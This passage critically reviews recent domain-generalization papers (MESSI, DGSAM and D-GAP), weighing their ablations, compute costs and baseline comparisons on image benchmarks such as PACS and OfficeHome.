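Shared models can reduce the computing needed for reruns. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,444 trained models for testing methods that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. The 120 models for PACS cover four test domains, six sets of starting weights and five random seeds. Such a collection could also provide a common baseline for OOD methods if those methods use the same augmentation and training length.

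### Three recent papers

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the controls needed to judge its method, MESSI. MESSI adds six small expert networks to a pretrained transformer, along with a router that weights their contributions for each image. Each expert aligns features only between the domains it handles. Averaged over PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, MESSI reaches 66.2%, while ERM reaches 59.8% with a ResNet-50 and 61.9% with the same transformer as MESSI. Using the same transformer for both methods therefore reduces the gap from 6.4 to 4.3 points.

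An experiment on PACS separates the method from its architecture.

| Training on PACS | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, transformer without experts | 86.2% |
| Experts, classification loss only | 89.1% |
| Experts, alignment between all domains | 87.1% |
| Experts, MESSI's selective alignment without the routing terms | 89.0% |
| Full MESSI | 90.9% |

The experts alone account for 2.9 of the 4.7 points, and the added losses for the other 1.8. Selective alignment avoids the harm done by aligning all domains, but on its own it gives no improvement over the classification loss. The improvement appears only with two further terms, which make the router more decisive and spread the images more evenly over the experts. These terms might work just as well without alignment, and a reader can look for a test of this in the appendix, where Nguyen and colleagues report versions with individual terms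 removed.

The methods are less evenly matched in compute, since MESSI takes 1,286 seconds for 1,000 training steps and GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts on the same transformer, takes 210, although MESSI is faster once trained. MESSI's average accuracy is 2.0 points higher than GMoE's 64.2%. A version of MESSI with a simpler alignment loss needs less compute but still takes about twice as long to train as GMoE, and its accuracy is nearly the same as GMoE's, at 64.3%. The evidence supports a gain from the full method on PACS at equal numbers of steps, but not a gain at equal compute or the claim that alignment is responsible.

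*DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) copies most of its baselines, but its results allow a factorial comparison with weight averaging. The method is a variant of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) that perturbs the weights for one training domain after another and reuses the gradients. With three training domains, it computes four domain gradients per step, while ERM computes three and ordinary SAM six. The paper's measured times imply that a DGSAM step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ERM step. The table shows averages over five datasets, recalculated from the results for each dataset.

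| | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.82% | 66.86% |
| DGSAM | 67.22% | 67.84% |
| Gap | 3.40 points | 0.98 points |

Combining DGSAM with SWAD, which averages weights, gains 2.4 points less than the sum of their separate gains, so most of DGSAM's advantage overlaps with that of weight averaging. ERM with SWAD comes within 0.4 points of DGSAM alone and takes less compute per step. Song and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because SWAD combines many networks. That objection doesn't apply when both ERM and DGSAM use SWAD, and DGSAM still leads on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

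That lead is not convincing because the results come from different experiments. ERM's results come from one earlier paper and SWAD's from another, while the DGSAM results are new. Published averages for ERM with a ResNet-50 on these five datasets include 63.3%, 63.8% and 64.2%, a range almost as wide as the remaining gap. CORAL's results differ even more between papers. On the four datasets that Nguyen and Song both use, CORAL with a ResNet-50 scores 1.7 points below ERM in Nguyen's table and 0.6 points above it in Song's. A small gain from DGSAM on top of averaging is plausible, but confirming it would require rerunning ERM with SWAD in the same set-up.

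The comparisons in *D-GAP*, the paper on gradient-guided augmentation, are the least controlled of the three. On PACS, the method leads FACT, an earlier augmentation that uses the same wave representation of images, by about 1 point. Wang and colleagues used FACT's published result because their own rerun scored slightly lower. Using the higher number favours FACT, but D-GAP uses unlabelled test images, while FACT was designed for domain generalization, without access to the test domain.

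The lower rerun is more worrying on datasets where there may be no published result to copy. On Galaxy10, where the task is to classify galaxies photographed by a different sky survey, D-GAP reaches 83.4% and the best generic alternative reaches 74.1%. The paper lists only one setting for each of nine baselines on this dataset, including a fixed weight of 1 for CORAL's penalty. Some of the 9.3-point lead could therefore come from poorly suited baseline settings.

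D-GAP's average lead on OfficeHome looks less general when the results are split by domain. The method leads the best alternative by 7.7 points on real photos, which account for about 70% of its average lead, but by only 0.4 to 2.2 points on the other three domains.

The ablation is better evidence for the gradient guidance itself, because Wang and colleagues replaced the guidance with fixed patterns and kept the rest of the method. Guidance beat the best fixed pattern by 0.8 points on iWildCam, 0.3 on Camelyon17 and 2.9 on Galaxy10, while the reported leads over generic methods were 2.1, 4.2 and 9.3 points. The experiments support using unlabelled test images for augmentation and suggest a smaller benefit from gradient guidance.
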